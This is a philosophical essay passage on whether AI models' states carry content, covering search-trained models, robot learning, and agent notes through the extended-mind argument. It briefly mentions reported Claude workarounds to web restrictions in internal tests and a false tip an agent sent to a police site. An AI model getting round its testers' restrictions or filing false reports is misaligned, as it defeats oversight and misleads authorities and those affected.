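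Developers can instead include the search tool in reinforcement learning. Search-R1, a method from 2025, gives a model questions and lets it write search queries as it reasons. Software returns passages, and the model can search again or answer. The reward depends on whether the final answer matches the reference answer. Training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely, including what to search for and when to stop. Poudel and colleagues report that this outperformed systems with a fixed search step on both general questions and questions that require several facts in turn. Another method, StepSearch, also rewards individual steps, taking into account how much new information a search adds and how much it repeats earlier ones.

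This training selects for using search results. A model that can't recall the answer to a question gets the reward only if it searches for something relevant and its activations preserve the passage's content until it answers. No single stored fact would help much across thousands of questions with different answers, so training favours general machinery for finding and using information. A temporary state that this machinery produces from a new page could then have the function of carrying information about the page's subject.

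It is less clear that training selects the machinery for handling *live* results. In ZeroSearch, developers simulate the search results during training, and the model later uses a real search engine. Its weights have never depended on a live result, yet the model can handle one. Similarly, when a pilot trained entirely in a simulator first reads a real aircraft's altimeter, her judgement is about the real altitude. A defender of teleosemantics could say the same of the model, but would have to explain the function of its states by what they were meant to prepare it for, which reintroduces the developers' intentions.

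Even with a real search engine, training could discourage up-to-date answers. Suppose the reference answer to "Who governs Pennsylvania?" dates from 2022. A model that searches in 2024 and answers "Shapiro" gets no reward, while a model that ignores the search results and answers "Wolf" is rewarded. Training would then favour answering from the weights rather than from the search results. Training can select states for following changes in the world only if both the search results and the standard of success change with the world.

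Some commercial training involves the real internet. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic is reviewing reinforcement learning environments in which Claude has internet access. In those environments, at least, training can adjust the weights in response to pages that people changed the same day.

Training with search still helps after release, when the weights no longer change, because a habit of checking goes out of date much more slowly than a stored fact. A model that has learned to look up office-holders before naming them will give fewer outdated answers than one that hasn't, even if both store the same outdated name.

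The question about raters also arises when a model is trained on actions. Suppose an agent gets a reward whenever a website accepts its form. It will learn to fill in the required fields and press the right button, but it will get the same reward for invented entries as for true ones. Any states that this training favours have the function of getting forms accepted. If the reward also depended on whether the entries were true, a false entry would be a failure by the standard used to train the agent. Haiku 4.5 may not have come to send its tip this way, but the example shows that acting on the world during training doesn't automatically give a model's states the function of representing the world correctly.

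### Robots that learn from what their movements achieve

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that the most interesting AI systems with bodies are now robot models whose training links perception and action to success. They mention Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence. On their account, training keeps some of these models' internal states because those states help the robot achieve the intended result.

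Suppose a robot learns to put a mug on a shelf. If it misjudges where the mug is, its gripper closes on air. The attempt fails because of the mug's position, whatever anyone believes or has written about it, whereas a rater can reward a false answer that sounds right. If training responds to these failed grasps, there is a good case that an internal state of the robot has the function of indicating where the mug is.

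This argument is weaker for a robot model that learns only by predicting recorded movements. If a person steered the arm for each recording, the model learns to continue that person's successful actions, much as the network trained on sensorigraph recordings does. The person's success explains why the recordings contain good movements, and the model's own success explains nothing until its attempts affect its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that training on the recordings still favours states about the mug, since the right movement depends on where the mug is. But then the robot gets its standard of success from people, as a model trained on ratings does.

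Wojciech Kryszak makes a broader objection in a comment on their post. Engineers also tune simple feedback controllers, such as those that hold an oven at a set temperature, and keep the settings that work. If being selected to guide successful behaviour is enough for content, the oven's controller should have content too. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that, because they hold that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding anything. Perhaps the controller does misrepresent the temperature when its sensor is faulty. Anyone who finds this absurd will want a further condition, and that condition may well exclude the robot too.

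A robot's training also covers a fairly narrow range of things. It may give the robot states about mugs, shelves and its own arm, but training on moving mugs doesn't select any state for indicating who governs Pennsylvania. If the same network can answer questions about politics, its states about governors still depend on text and ratings. A robot with frozen weights can also go out of date. Its cameras will show that a mug has moved, but if it learned during training that the mugs are in the left-hand cupboard, it will keep looking there first after someone rearranges the kitchen.

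### Which part has the content

Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open what carries the content when a model works with tools. The apple order also helps with this question. Suppose the grocer sells out of apples an hour before the agent starts work.

| What might carry the content | How long it lasts | Would it differ if apples were still in stock? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Until the developer retires the model | No |
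| The activations at one step | One computation | Yes, if the stock page is in the context |
| The agent's context | Until the task ends | Yes, once the agent has opened the page |
| The agent and the grocer's database together | As long as they stay connected | Yes, as soon as the grocer updates the database |

Coelho Mollo and Millière want a theory of content to identify which states carry content and to help predict what happens when we change them. By that standard, the first three rows are worth distinguishing, because changing what each describes has different effects. If we alter the weights so that the model confuses apples with pears, every customer's order may go wrong. If we alter the stock figure in one agent's context, only that agent's order may go wrong. If we alter the activations at a single step, the agent might recover at the next step by attending to the stock figure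 again. The agent's talk of apples therefore seems to depend on all three.

Unlike the other rows, the last row includes the database as part of the system. If that is right, the system represents the apples as sold out before the agent opens the page.

### Otto's notebook and the agent's notes

Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for drawing the boundary so widely in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and goes. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto, because his notebook plays the same role for him as Inga's memory does for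 her.

Clark and Chalmers count the entries in Otto's notebook as beliefs, but not everything a person could look up. The notebook is always with him, he can find things in it easily, and he trusts what it contains without checking. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether to require this.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, asked whether a language model with retrieval could be an extended system of this kind. They built Digital Andy, which answers questions as Clark might. They divided 58 of his publications, nearly a million words, into 7,931 paragraphs. When a user asks a question, an application finds the twenty paragraphs whose vectors are closest to the question's and puts them in the context of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. It can instead retrieve five longer sections. The paragraphs work as an external memory, separate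 from the memory in the model's weights, which the researchers never changed.

Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy isn't an extended AI system, although it at first looks like a good example of one because the model's weights alone don't explain how well it answers. Their conclusion is notable because the group includes one of the two philosophers who proposed the extended mind.

Digital Andy's design suggests one reason to agree. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum, and if the first page doesn't help, he turns to another. In Digital Andy, the application runs the search before the model runs, and the model cannot retrieve a different paragraph. An agent that chooses its own searches is closer to Otto in this respect.

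The open web is still a poor notebook, though, because strangers write it and change it without notice, and the agent has never accepted most of what is there. Much of what the agent finds doesn't deserve its trust, and it sometimes rejects information it should believe, as Gemini 3 did.

A file of notes that an agent keeps for itself fits much better. Suppose an agent does a family's weekly shopping and saves a note that the grocer doesn't deliver on Sundays. In June, the grocer starts Sunday deliveries. On a Wednesday, when the agent isn't running, there are no activations, and the weights contain nothing about this grocer. Yet it seems natural to say that the agent is wrong about Sundays, because it will read the note and rely on it the next time it plans the shopping. If the agent is wrong on Wednesday, the note must be part of what is wrong.

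The note may have a meaning that it doesn't borrow from people, though a critic could call it just a false sentence with the same borrowed meaning as a line in a railway timetable. People may never read the note, and the agent might write it in abbreviations that nobody else could follow. The note is then about Sunday deliveries because of how the agent wrote it and will use it. Some developers train agents to keep such notes. Poudel and colleagues describe MemSearcher, in which reinforcement learning covers the whole loop, including a short memory that the model rewrites after each search. Training then favours ways of writing notes that help later steps succeed, so a note can have the function of carrying information to those steps. This is the strongest case for saying that a system can have content that neither its weights nor its current activations have.

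### Having access and having the content

The usual objection to the extended mind is that being able to consult something doesn't make its content yours. A student whose library card gives access to every book on Byzantine law doesn't thereby know any Byzantine law. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue more generally that a causal connection between a mind and an object, however close, doesn't make the object part of the mind.

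The objection is convincing for web search. If access were enough, an agent with a search tool would represent everything on the web, including both sides of every disagreement. It would represent Marit Oakes both as having turned back and as still heading west. We also couldn't explain its mistakes in the ordinary way. When an agent promises apples that have sold out, the obvious explanation is that it hasn't checked the stock. But if access were enough, the system would already contain that information, because the grocer's page was one call away.

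The argument is less convincing against the notes. A defender of the extended mind can point out that Inga also has to retrieve the address from her memory before she can use it. Similarly, what a model stores in its weights about Peano doesn't affect an answer until the context activates it. So the need for a further step can't be what distinguishes possessing information from merely having access to it.

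It seems better to draw the line by the stored item's history. Training shaped the weights for the model's later use, and the agent wrote its notes for its own later use. The grocer's database exists for the grocer and would be the same if this agent had never been built. On this view, the agent gains a state about the sold-out apples only when it reads the page, and until then the information belongs to the grocer. The line isn't perfectly sharp, since a family could write notes for the agent, or two agents could share a file. But it explains why there is a case for counting the note about Sundays as part of the system, and no such case for the open web.

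By that distinction, the false tip was not part of the agent after the activations that produced it had gone. It stayed in the police site's records, but the agent hadn't written it for its own later use and had no plan to read it again. Bot Mutiny, citing the news site TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September.
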